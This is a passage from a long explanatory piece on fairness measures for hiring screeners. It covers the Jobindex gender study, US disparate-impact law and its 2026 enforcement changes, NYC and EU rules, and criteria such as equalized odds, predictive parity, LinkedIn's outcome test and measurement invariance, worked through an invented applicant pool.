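The largest recent test of this kind for gender is Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), from Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal, where Kaya works. They chose conditional demographic parity after earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and companies about what fairness should mean.

Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first been shown a list of 100 candidates, produced by an algorithm that scores how well each CV matches the job advertisement. They can work through this list before doing their own search, or skip it. The search results hide candidates' names, photographs and gender. For the analysis, the researchers used the gender that candidates had reported, or inferred it from first names when none was reported.

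The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates. Candidates are counted once for each vacancy they were contacted about. For each month, the researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, then averaged the monthly ratios.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| **Recruiter who skipped the algorithm's list** | 0.81 |
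| **Algorithm alone** | 0.70 |
| **Recruiter who checked the list** | 0.85 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacted after a further search | 0.88 |

The row for the algorithm alone is hypothetical and assumes that Jobindex automatically contacted the algorithm's top candidates for each vacancy, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted. The resulting selection-rate ratio would be well below four-fifths. The ratios for both groups of recruiters are above it, but only just for those who skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers use the threshold only as an illustration and warn that a US rule of thumb may not suit Europe.

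The paper concludes that recruiters and the algorithm together produce the fairest lists. The evidence that recruiters improve on the algorithm is quite strong, because the comparison holds within the same vacancies. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the algorithm's top candidates and 0.85 for the people the recruiters contacted.

The evidence that seeing the list makes recruiters fairer is weaker. Recruiters decided when to check it, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked, so the vacancies where they checked it may differ from those where they didn't. The paper also gives the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 as 0.063, when it is 0.041, which casts some doubt on the significance test reported beside it.

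None of these ratios compares qualified women with qualified men. For the main results, Q was every CV available online that month, so the measure was in effect ordinary demographic parity. A nurse counted in the denominator even when the vacancy was for an electrician. If employers had advertised mostly male-dominated jobs, the ratio would have fallen below 1 even if no recruiter had passed over a suitable woman.

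A second analysis addresses part of this problem by comparing women and men within each job category. Women were contacted at a higher rate than men in only 13 of 87 categories. Men had the higher rate even in some categories where most of the CVs were women's, such as childcare (63.7%). The mix of occupations therefore can't explain the whole disparity. Differences in qualifications within a category might still explain some of it, but Kaya and Bogers could not test this with hiring outcomes because Jobindex does not know which contacted candidates were hired.

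### What US law requires

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, has three steps. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

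The statute contains no numerical threshold. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb, and the Guidelines allow a smaller difference to count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

A ratio of 0.75 would not make the perfect screener unlawful. The employer would have to justify the screener, which would be easy with proof that everyone who passed could do the job and nobody else could. The original screener is more likely to escape scrutiny, because its ratio of 0.83 might end the inquiry before anyone checked how it treated qualified women. A significance test would probably not reopen the inquiry, because a difference of five points or more would occur in about one pool in twelve even if women and men had the same underlying chance of passing.

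Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact should *validate* it by producing evidence that it is related to the job. One accepted method is to show that scores predict job performance or correlate with it. Such a study records both scores and performance for the same people, so an employer could use it to calculate a TPR for each gender, although a study of existing staff would leave out everyone the employer had rejected. The Guidelines do not require that calculation, but where a study is feasible, they call for checking whether a group's lower scores correspond to lower performance on the job. This check is closer to the TPR gap than the four-fifths rule is, but it compares score differences with performance differences, while the TPR gap compares the shares of qualified women and men who pass.

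#### Federal enforcement in 2026

The federal government now opposes this approach. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of the employer's likely intent.

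The opinion's main argument is that such liability pushes employers to decide by race or sex. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven had to either use the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, and risk a lawsuit, or throw the results out. Even a perfect screener creates the same pressure. In the invented pool, an employer using it could avoid a dispute by rejecting 13 qualified men.

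The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore presume that selection procedures are job-related, and reserve liability for those with no plausible connection to the job. It would also require claimants to prove that an alternative works equally well at no greater cost. This would remove most of the pressure on the employer with the perfect screener. But it would also protect many employers whose screeners reject capable women by accident, because even a keyword filter that misses 40% of qualified women has a plausible connection to the job.

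The opinion binds neither courts nor private claimants. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable, since the opinion lacks the force of law. The Guidelines themselves are on their way out:

- The Office of Personnel Management removed them from the rules for the federal government's own hiring on 31 July 2026, a change that NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* expects to have little practical effect on private employers.
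- The EEOC planned to issue a final rule withdrawing its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the employment law firm Ogletree.
- By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

On that timetable, the Guidelines formally remain in effect at the end of 2026. Withdrawing them would not change Title VII, and private claimants and state agencies could still sue. Ogletree points out that employers would lose the standard method of proving that a screener is job-related, but would still have to prove it if a claimant showed a disparity. Courts might keep using the Guidelines' validation principles.

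### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

Under the city's rules, the auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. That can be misleading when an employer is selective. If the screener in the invented pool gave scores, the audit would compare the shares of women and men who score in the top half, although only the top 28% of applicants get an interview.

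Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply with it, though the employer might be breaking other laws. The audit does not have to establish who was qualified.

Unlike the four-fifths rule, the EU's AI Act prescribes no fairness measure. Systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates count as high-risk under the Act, so suppliers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Suppliers must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. They could report separate TPRs for women and men to show this, but they could also choose another measure. Employers that use the system must monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it.

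These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so when suppliers must comply depends on whether the EU adopted the proposal and in what form. The postponement would not add a required fairness measure.

None of these three sets of rules requires anyone to calculate a TPR, so an employer could comply with all of them without learning what share of qualified women its screener rejects.

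### Audits that combine many jobs

New York's rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Evidence from 2026 suggests that combining them can conceal large disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a Stanford-led study, also tested its vendor's recommendations against the four-fifths rule. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, covers 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,700 positions at 150 employers.

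The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the recommendations. When they examined each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool recommended their group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-recommended group. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian candidates at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 40,000 of their applications would have gone forward.

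Disparities in opposite directions had cancelled out, as they can when a tester averages TPR gaps across jobs. US law normally assesses adverse impact one position at a time, so a vendor's clean overall audit gives an employer little assurance about its own vacancies. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the trade journalist Jackie Dunham that the legal risk falls on the hiring employer. Vendors may also be liable, since the judge in a continuing case against Workday, a large HR software supplier, has ruled that the company can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

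The study's adverse-impact results are about race, so they don't show how the tool treated women. They also compare selection rates, so the 40,000 applications are not a count of qualified people whom the tool wrongly rejected. For some positions, the share of applicants who were qualified may have differed between groups, in which case equal selection rates would have sent forward more unqualified applicants. For others, the tool may have rejected qualified Black and Asian applicants at an even higher rate than the impact ratio implies.

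## Comparison with equalized odds and predictive parity

Equalized odds and predictive parity, like the TPR gap, distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones, which selection rates do not. Unlike the TPR gap, both criteria also count the unqualified applicants who pass.

### Equalized odds

Equalized odds consists of two conditions:

- P(passed | qualified, woman) = P(passed | qualified, man)
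- P(passed | unqualified, woman) = P(passed | unqualified, man)

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates for women and men. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. In the invented pool, the screener passes 40 of the 300 unqualified women (13.3%) and 30 of the 400 unqualified men (7.5%). It violates both conditions of equalized odds because it passes qualified women less often than qualified men, but unqualified women more often than unqualified men.

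The FPR helps explain the TPR gap. If the screener judged women's CVs as accurately as men's but applied a higher cutoff to women, fewer qualified and unqualified women would pass, and the women's FPR would be lower than the men's. A lower TPR with a higher FPR suggests instead that the screener is worse at distinguishing qualified from unqualified women. A qualified man is ten times as likely to pass as an unqualified man, but a qualified woman is only 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unqualified woman. As the separate cutoffs showed, changing the women's cutoff would not fix this. However, the same pattern could arise if more of the women, qualified or not, were close to the standard, where any screener makes most of its mistakes.

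Hardt and colleagues value the FPR condition because it penalises a model that is accurate only for the majority. But an employer can also meet this condition, like equal opportunity, by making worse decisions about the majority. Hardt and colleagues work out which pairs of rates an employer can reach using only the screener's yes-or-no answers, each applicant's group and a random number generator. In the invented pool, the employer can match the men's rates to the women's, but not the reverse. It could equalise both rates by rejecting a random 23% of the men who passed and passing a random 8% of the men who did not. Thirty qualified men would lose their interviews, about 23 more unqualified men would get one, and no woman would benefit.

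### Predictive parity

Predictive parity starts from the people who passed and asks how many of them are qualified:

P(qualified | passed, woman) = P(qualified | passed, man)

Predictive parity means equal precision for women and men. In the invented pool, precision is 60/100 = 60% for women and 150/180 = 83% for men. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the psychologist Robert Linn introduced the criterion in 1973 without recommending it.

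These two figures alone might suggest that the screener favours women, because the women who pass are less often qualified, while the TPRs suggest that it favours men. Both differences arise because the screener assesses women's CVs poorly, so it rejects many qualified women and passes many unqualified ones.

Equal opportunity protects qualified applicants who are waiting for a decision, while precision matters to the employer, which wastes 40 of its 100 interviews with women and 30 of its 180 with men on unqualified applicants. Equal precision does not in itself help the employer, which gains from high precision. The employer could equalise the two figures by interviewing another 70 unqualified men, but that would lower precision for men to 60% and waste more time.

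Equal precision matters more to people who have already passed. If interviewers learn that 40% of the women sent to them are unqualified, compared with 17% of the men, they have a reason to trust a woman's pass less. The 60 qualified women who got through would then face more doubt than the 150 qualified men. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) similarly argues that if a score means different things for different groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently.

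Predictive parity does not limit how many qualified people a screener rejects. A screener that passed 150 qualified and 30 unqualified men, but only five of 100 qualified women and one unqualified woman, would have a precision of 83% for both sexes. It would satisfy predictive parity while rejecting 95 qualified women.

### One identity, three criteria

There are two ways to count the qualified people who pass. One is to multiply the number who pass by precision, and the other is to multiply the number who are qualified by the TPR. Dividing both by the number of applicants gives:

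precision × selection rate = TPR × base rate

and so:

TPR = precision × selection rate ÷ base rate

For women in the invented pool, this is 0.60 × 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60. For men, it is 0.833 × 0.30 ÷ 0.333 = 0.75.

If precision and selection rate are both equal across groups, only the base rate can differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the lower base rate must have the higher TPR. More generally, when base rates differ, a screener can equalise any two of precision, selection rate and TPR, but not all three unless it passes no qualified people. The table shows three screeners for the invented pool, each with two of the three equal.

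| What is equal | Women passed (qualified + unqualified) | Men passed (qualified + unqualified) | Precision, women and men | Selection rate, women and men | TPR, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision and selection rate** | 84 + 28 | 126 + 42 | 75%, 75% | 28%, 28% | 84%, 63% |
| **Precision and TPR** | 75 + 25 | 150 + 50 | 75%, 75% | 25%, 33% | 75%, 75% |
| **Selection rate and TPR** | 70 + 42 | 140 + 28 | 62.5%, 83% | 28%, 28% | 70%, 70% |

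An employer that required equal precision and equal selection rates would give qualified women a 21-point advantage in TPR. With equal precision and equal TPRs, the impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, which is 0.75 here, so the screener would fail the four-fifths rule.

### The impossibility results

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerned COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the program's high-risk ratings satisfied predictive parity.

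Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were compatible and, given the data, that one led to the other. She connected the rates with an equation, which in the terms used here is:

FPR = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

This gives an FPR of 0.333 × 0.667 × 0.60 = 0.133 for women in the invented pool and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.075 for men. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their FPRs and TPRs cannot both be equal. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal FPRs, unequal TPRs or both.

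The equation allows an exception when precision is 100%. Suppose a cautious screener passes 50 of the 100 qualified women, 100 of the 200 qualified men and nobody else. The TPR is 50%, the FPR is zero and precision is 100% for both genders, even though the base rates differ.

Chouldechova's result rules out combining predictive parity with equalized odds, but not with equal opportunity. The second screener in the table above satisfies both predictive parity and equal opportunity, though its FPR is 8.3% for women and 12.5% for men. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, because unequal error rates in sentencing give people who behaved alike different penalties on average.

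Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores that estimate each person's chance of being qualified. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the women with a given score, the share who are qualified equals the score, and the same is true of the men.
- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified women and qualified men have the same average score.
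- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified women and unqualified men have the same average score.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the available information allows perfect prediction. The invented pool shows why. Let *x* be the average score of unqualified people and *y* the average score of qualified people, each the same for women and men. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it:

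- Women: 300*x* + 100*y* = 100
- Men: 400*x* + 200*y* = 200

These simplify to 3*x* + *y* = 1 and 2*x* + *y* = 1. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. One of them gives every applicant the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help the employer choose between applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must come close to perfect prediction, unless the base rates are nearly equal.

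The cautious screener's predictions are far from perfect, but it does not contradict this theorem because it is not calibrated. Predictive parity applies only to people who pass, while calibration also applies to those who are rejected. Of the people the screener rejects, 14% of the women are qualified, compared with 20% of the men.

Both results apply to human recruiters as much as to software. In the invented pool, base rates of 25% and 33% make some inequality unavoidable, but they do not require a TPR gap of −15 points. The screener's FPR, precision and selection rates also differ between women and men.

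### Thorndike's rule

Thorndike's 1971 rule requires the ratio of selection rate to base rate to be equal across groups. In the invented pool, the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 1.00 for women and 0.30 ÷ 0.333 = 0.90 for men. The screener passes as many women as there are qualified women, but only nine men for every ten qualified men, so women do slightly better by this rule.

The rule requires only the number of qualified people in each group, not their identities, so an employer could estimate that number from a random sample of the pool. As with selection rates, the drawback is that the wrong people can pass. The screener that passed 100 unqualified women and no qualified ones would also score 1.00.

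By the identity above, Thorndike's ratio equals TPR divided by precision. Hutchinson and Mitchell place it in the middle of a family of measures:

(TP + *a* × FP) ÷ (TP + *b* × FN)

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, this is the TPR. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, it is one divided by precision. Thorndike's rule sets both to 1. Intermediate values would give compromises between equal opportunity and predictive parity, which might suit a dispute between applicants and employers. Hutchinson and Mitchell do not recommend any values, and they repeat Darlington's warning that a rule closely related to Thorndike's is a compromise that "may end up satisfying nobody".

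### LinkedIn's outcome test

In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), who worked at LinkedIn, rejected both equalized odds and equal precision. They started from the principle of "equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates", which requires a woman and a man with the same qualifications to get the same score. This differs from Hardt and colleagues' criterion, also called equal opportunity, which requires equal TPRs.

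Yu and Saint-Jacques wanted a measure that captured only the bias an algorithm adds, not the biases of recruiters and job seekers, and that did not change merely because qualifications were distributed differently in the two groups. Precision fails the second requirement. In one of their examples, an employer hires everyone with at least a 60% chance of success. The average success rate of those hired is 78% in one group and 75% in the other, only because the groups have different mixes of strong and borderline candidates. In another example, precision is 90% in both groups even though the algorithm under-scores one group by 0.2, so its members need an 80% chance of success to get through while the others need 60%.

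Their case against equalized odds is weaker. They correctly show that accurate scores can violate it when the groups' qualifications differ. But they are wrong that an algorithm can satisfy it while scoring one group backwards, giving the best candidates the lowest scores. Successful people would then tend to have high scores in one group and low scores in the other, which equalized odds prohibits.

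An alternative, the *outcome test*, comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination. If an employer demands more of women than of men, the weakest women selected will perform better than the weakest men selected. The test therefore compares the outcomes of women and men who only just passed. For an algorithm that ranks people, it compares outcomes at every score, because each place in a ranking is a different opportunity.

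The scores described earlier for the invented pool allow a rough version of this test. Of the 15 women who scored between 60 and 63, just above the cutoff, five are qualified (33%). Of the 33 men who scored between 60 and 64, 12 are qualified (36%). These groups are far too small to establish a difference, but there is no sign here that women had to meet a higher standard than men at the cutoff. The TPR gap is still −15 points, much as Hedden's two rooms had unequal error rates despite accurate labels.

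An employer can carry out the outcome test without learning anything about the people it rejected, which is a big practical advantage over measuring a TPR. But the test cannot show how many qualified people the screener missed.

#### What the test found

Yu and Saint-Jacques tested old versions of two LinkedIn algorithms. One of them, InstaJob, decided which members to notify about a new job by predicting whether a member would apply if notified and whether a recruiter would then pay attention to the application. Men had better outcomes than women with similar scores, including just above the cutoff, so the algorithm was under-scoring men. In a simulation, correcting this while sending the same number of notifications for each job moved some notifications from women to men and raised the total outcome by almost 1%.

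People You May Know, which suggests professional contacts, had the opposite bias. Women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so it was under-scoring women. (The paper also says that correcting the scores moved men up the rankings and women down, which contradicts this finding and is presumably a slip.)

Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, had already extended the test to cases where an auditor can see only the ranking, each person's gender and the outcomes. If a ranking is unbiased, swapping a woman with the man directly below her should not improve results on average. Using InstaJob scores for about 193,000 jobs, they ranked up to 11 notified candidates for each job. At all ten positions where a woman could be ranked directly above a man, the men had better average outcomes than the women directly above them, significantly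 so at eight. This supports the finding about InstaJob but is not independent evidence, because it concerns the same algorithm. Roth and colleagues note that the test can miss a small bias, because a higher-ranked candidate may be so much better than the next that a slight penalty does not change the order.

#### What counts as a good outcome

The InstaJob result depends heavily on the outcome LinkedIn chose. Suppose a woman and a man could do a job equally well, but he is more likely to apply if notified. The algorithm can give him a higher score and still pass the outcome test. If her lower score means she isn't notified, a tester who defines "qualified" as able to do the job would count her as a false negative.

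This is a realistic concern. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021) reported that LinkedIn's earlier matching algorithms had referred more men than women for open roles, partly because they ranked candidates by their likelihood of applying or responding to a recruiter. Yu and Saint-Jacques treat women's greater reluctance to apply, and any prejudice among recruiters, as human bias that LinkedIn should address by changing the product, for example by telling applicants how they compare with others. They leave open whether the algorithm's objective is fair. Their test is therefore good evidence about whether scores mean the same thing for women and men, but not about whether qualified women get equal chances.

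### What LinkedIn and others did next

LinkedIn turned this approach into company policy. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) say that when an algorithm allocates scarce opportunities, they require by default that people with the same score have the same average outcomes, regardless of group. They call this predictive parity, but it is closer to calibration and stricter than equal precision among those who pass. They concede that the rule can preserve the status quo and even harm underrepresented groups, and call it a "conscious choice". LinkedIn addresses unequal results separately, through features such as prompts shown to recruiters when women are underrepresented in a search.

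People Also Viewed, which recommends profiles, illustrates the policy. At the same score, women had better outcomes than men, with a gap of 13.3%. Methods that did not give the model members' gender cut the gap to 10.7% at best, while recalibrating the scores by gender removed it in offline tests. In a live experiment, recalibration also reduced the gap and increased people's use of the recommendations by 2%. But a US employer that adjusted CV scores by sex in this way would probably violate the ban on adjusted test scores.

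Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also recognise that qualified people may never be recommended if their group has seldom used the site, because the algorithm has no good outcomes to learn from. They propose using perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified but whose suitability the model cannot yet predict. Like interviewing a sample of rejected applicants, this would supply some of the data needed to estimate a TPR.

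Another reason to doubt that calibration is a demanding standard is that ordinary training tends to produce it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that a model trained only for accuracy will be close to calibrated for each group if its predictions are nearly as good as the best possible predictions from the same data plus group membership. When base rates differ and outcomes are hard to predict, such a model will also violate equalized odds. The gap in People Also Viewed shows that ordinary training doesn't always produce calibration.

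Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report that Meta also builds on predictive parity but focuses on cases near the decision boundary, while Google extends equality of opportunity and tries to close gaps in false-positive rates.

Outsiders usually cannot see outcomes. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), an independent audit of LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, inferred candidates' gender from their profiles and measured how prominently each group appeared in the results. It found gender disparities in the early ranks, including the first 100 places. These disparities don't refute LinkedIn's claim to treat equally qualified people alike, because visibility in a ranking is closer to a selection rate than to an outcome test.

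LinkedIn's more recent work concerns race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) combines estimates based on surnames and locations with a small set of self-reported data, using encryption and added noise to protect members' privacy. The method makes it possible to measure fairness by race, but it does not determine which fairness measure to use.

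### The criteria side by side

The table shows the results of all the criteria for the invented pool. Women fare worse than men on selection rate and TPR. FPR, precision and Thorndike's ratio suggest, if anything, that the screener is more lenient with women, and the outcome test shows little difference. An employer could therefore choose a criterion that makes the same screener look biased against women, biased against men or roughly neutral.

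| Criterion | What it compares | Women | Men | Data needed | Errors it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity** | Selection rate | 25% | 30% | Gender and decision for every applicant | Both kinds, since it has no record of who is qualified |
| **Conditional demographic parity** | Selection rate among people with the required degree | 45% | 55% | The same, plus who has the degree | Both kinds, among people with the degree |
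| **Thorndike's rule** | Selection rate ÷ base rate | 1.00 | 0.90 | Decisions, plus the number of qualified people in each group | False negatives offset by an equal number of false positives |
| **Equal opportunity** | TPR | 60% | 75% | Labels that identify qualified applicants, including those rejected | False positives |
| **Equalized odds** | TPR and FPR | 60% and 13.3% | 75% and 7.5% | Labels for all applicants | Neither kind |
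| **Predictive parity** | Precision | 60% | 83% | Labels for people who passed | False negatives |
| **Outcome test** | Share qualified just above the cutoff | 33% | 36% | Scores, plus labels for people just above the cutoff | False negatives, and false positives well above the cutoff |

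## A gap can arise when equals are treated equally

Some qualified applicants barely meet the standard for a job, while others far exceed it. Any useful screener will pass the stronger applicants more often. If the qualified women and men in a pool differ in how far they exceed the standard, their TPRs can differ even though the screener treats each woman exactly as it treats a man of the same ability.

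Suppose a screener passes 90% of strong candidates and 50% of adequate ones, whatever their gender. Half of the qualified men are strong, but only a quarter of the qualified women are.

- TPR of men = 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 70%
- TPR of women = 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 60%

The gap of −10 points is the 25-point difference in the share of strong candidates multiplied by the 0.40 difference between the two pass rates. Removing every trace of gender from the CVs would not change it. This is the most serious technical objection to reading a TPR gap as bias.

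### The theorem

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, proved that the example is typical. In their model, a person's test score *X* depends on ability θ and a random error ε:

*X* = τ + λθ + ε

The constants τ and λ convert ability into a score. Ability and error both follow normal curves. People are qualified if their ability is above a bar, and they pass if their score is above a cutoff. The test treats equals equally if τ, λ and the typical size of the errors are the same for both groups, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*. The chance of passing then depends on ability alone:

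P(passed | ability θ, woman) = P(passed | ability θ, man)

Even so, if the two groups have the same spread of ability but different averages, the group with the higher average has the higher TPR. It also has higher precision and a higher false positive rate.

A gap can arise because a test makes most of its mistakes about people near the bar. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with an average of 0 for the men in a pool and −0.5 for the women. The bar and the cutoff are both 0, and the test's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Someone at the bar has a 50% chance of passing, someone half a standard deviation above it has 69%, and someone two standard deviations above it has 98%. But 49% of the qualified women are within half a standard deviation of the bar, compared with 38% of the qualified men. The TPR is therefore about 71% for women and 75% for men.

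Borsboom and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every subgroup changes when the subgroups are combined. The subgroups here are levels of ability, as jobs A and B were in the pooled example. In their two-level illustration, the test wrongly rejects 16% of qualified people at the lower level and 2% at the higher one. A group with 80% of its qualified members at the lower level therefore has a false negative rate of 13%, while a group with 20% at that level has a rate of 5%.

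*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects an error in the original result for groups with unequal spreads. It also shows that the theorem extends beyond normal distributions to a broad family of single-peaked distributions, and to any test on which the chance of passing rises with ability. When only the averages differ, the TPRs are equal only if the upper tail of the distribution is exponential. An exponential tail has the same shape beyond any point, so the qualified members of both groups would have the same distribution of ability above the bar.

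#### How large the effect is

Borsboom and colleagues simulated two equally large groups whose average abilities differed by one standard deviation. The test selected the top 5% or 25% of scorers across both groups, and the same share with the highest true ability counted as qualified. A perfectly reliable test produced no gap. With less reliable tests, the groups' TPRs consistently differed by 5 to 10 points, and their precision differed by as much as 20 points.

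A difference in average ability would explain little of the gap in the invented pool. If ability is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, base rates of 25% for women and 33% for men imply that the women's average is about a quarter of a standard deviation below the men's. A screener with the accuracy needed to produce the men's results would pass about 73% of qualified women and 6% of unqualified women, whereas the rates in the pool are 60% and 13%.

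Equal treatment could still produce those figures if the women varied much less in ability than the men. If women's abilities were half as spread out as men's and the base rate were the same, the same screener would pass about 60% of qualified women and 12% of unqualified ones. The error rates therefore don't rule out equal treatment, but anyone who offers it as the explanation has to defend this strong assumption about the applicants.

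### One cutoff for two groups

In Cole's Case B, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants again compete for 100 places. The same regression line predicts later performance from test scores in both groups. Minority applicants average one standard deviation lower than majority applicants on the test and half a standard deviation lower in performance, so 31% of the minority and 50% of the majority could succeed.

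| | Cutoff, minority | Cutoff, majority | Minority selected | Majority selected | TPR, minority | TPR, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One cutoff** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% | about 10% | about 37% |
| **Equal TPR** | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% | 32% | 32% |

Under the single cutoff, applicants from both groups need at least a 66% chance of success to get a place. Under the two cutoffs, the minimum is about 50% for the minority and 68% for the majority.

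But Case B does not treat equals equally in Borsboom and colleagues' sense, because people who would perform equally well do not get the same scores, even though people with the same score have the same prospects. At any given level of performance, minority applicants score three quarters of a standard deviation lower on average than majority applicants. Among people who would perform one standard deviation above the pass mark, the single cutoff selects about 13% of the minority and 40% of the majority.

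Equal treatment can therefore mean making the same decision about people with the same evidence of ability, or giving the same chance to people with the same ability. According to Borsboom and colleagues, the psychologist Roger Millsap had already shown that a test can't generally do both when groups differ in ability. They prefer to define an unbiased test by the second meaning. An employer defending a single cutoff usually means the first, because employers never observe ability directly.

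### Calibration and the margin

A score is *calibrated* across groups if it means the same thing for women and men. For every score *s*:

P(qualified | score *s*, woman) = P(qualified | score *s*, man)

Liu and colleagues call this property *sufficiency*. They use "calibration" only for the stricter condition in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which also requires the score to equal that probability. The scores in Case B satisfy the looser condition.

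*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) points out that when a classifier isn't calibrated, a single cutoff can hold two groups to different standards. COMPAS risk scores are an example. In the Florida data examined in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who detained everyone with a seven or above would be holding women to a harsher standard.

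Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's chance of the outcome as accurately as possible and applying one cutoff to everybody. Whether this is fair depends on what happens to people close to the cutoff, who are at the margin. A TPR averages over all qualified people, including many who are far from the cutoff. Economists call such a figure *infra-marginal*, and the difficulty of inferring discrimination from it is the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that gaps in error rates are better evidence of how risk is distributed in each group than of how good the decisions are. LinkedIn's outcome test follows the same reasoning.

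Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of the paper, use diabetes screening to illustrate the problem. They estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 US adults and applied a recommended rule of testing anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. The rule would test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. Equalising those rates would mean testing some people at lower risk while missing others at higher risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single cutoff violates both equal selection rates and equal false positive rates. The same proof covers TPRs if the two outcomes are swapped with each other and so are the two decisions.

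The diabetes example is persuasive partly because nobody at low risk wants an unnecessary blood test, and there are enough tests for everyone. Nearly all job applicants want an interview, and places are limited. Departing from the single cutoff in hiring moves interviews from one group to another, whereas in the diabetes example it can leave members of both groups worse off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recognise this difference and analyse decisions with limited places separately.

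Corbett-Davies and Goel's critique also bears on the argument that equal error rates encourage better prediction. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate, yet the 2018 paper's model ranked them by risk slightly more accurately than it ranked white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the scores were barely better than random. This is a good objection to treating an error-rate gap as proof of poor data, but it doesn't show that an employer would find it worthwhile to make its screener worse.

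#### What calibration allows

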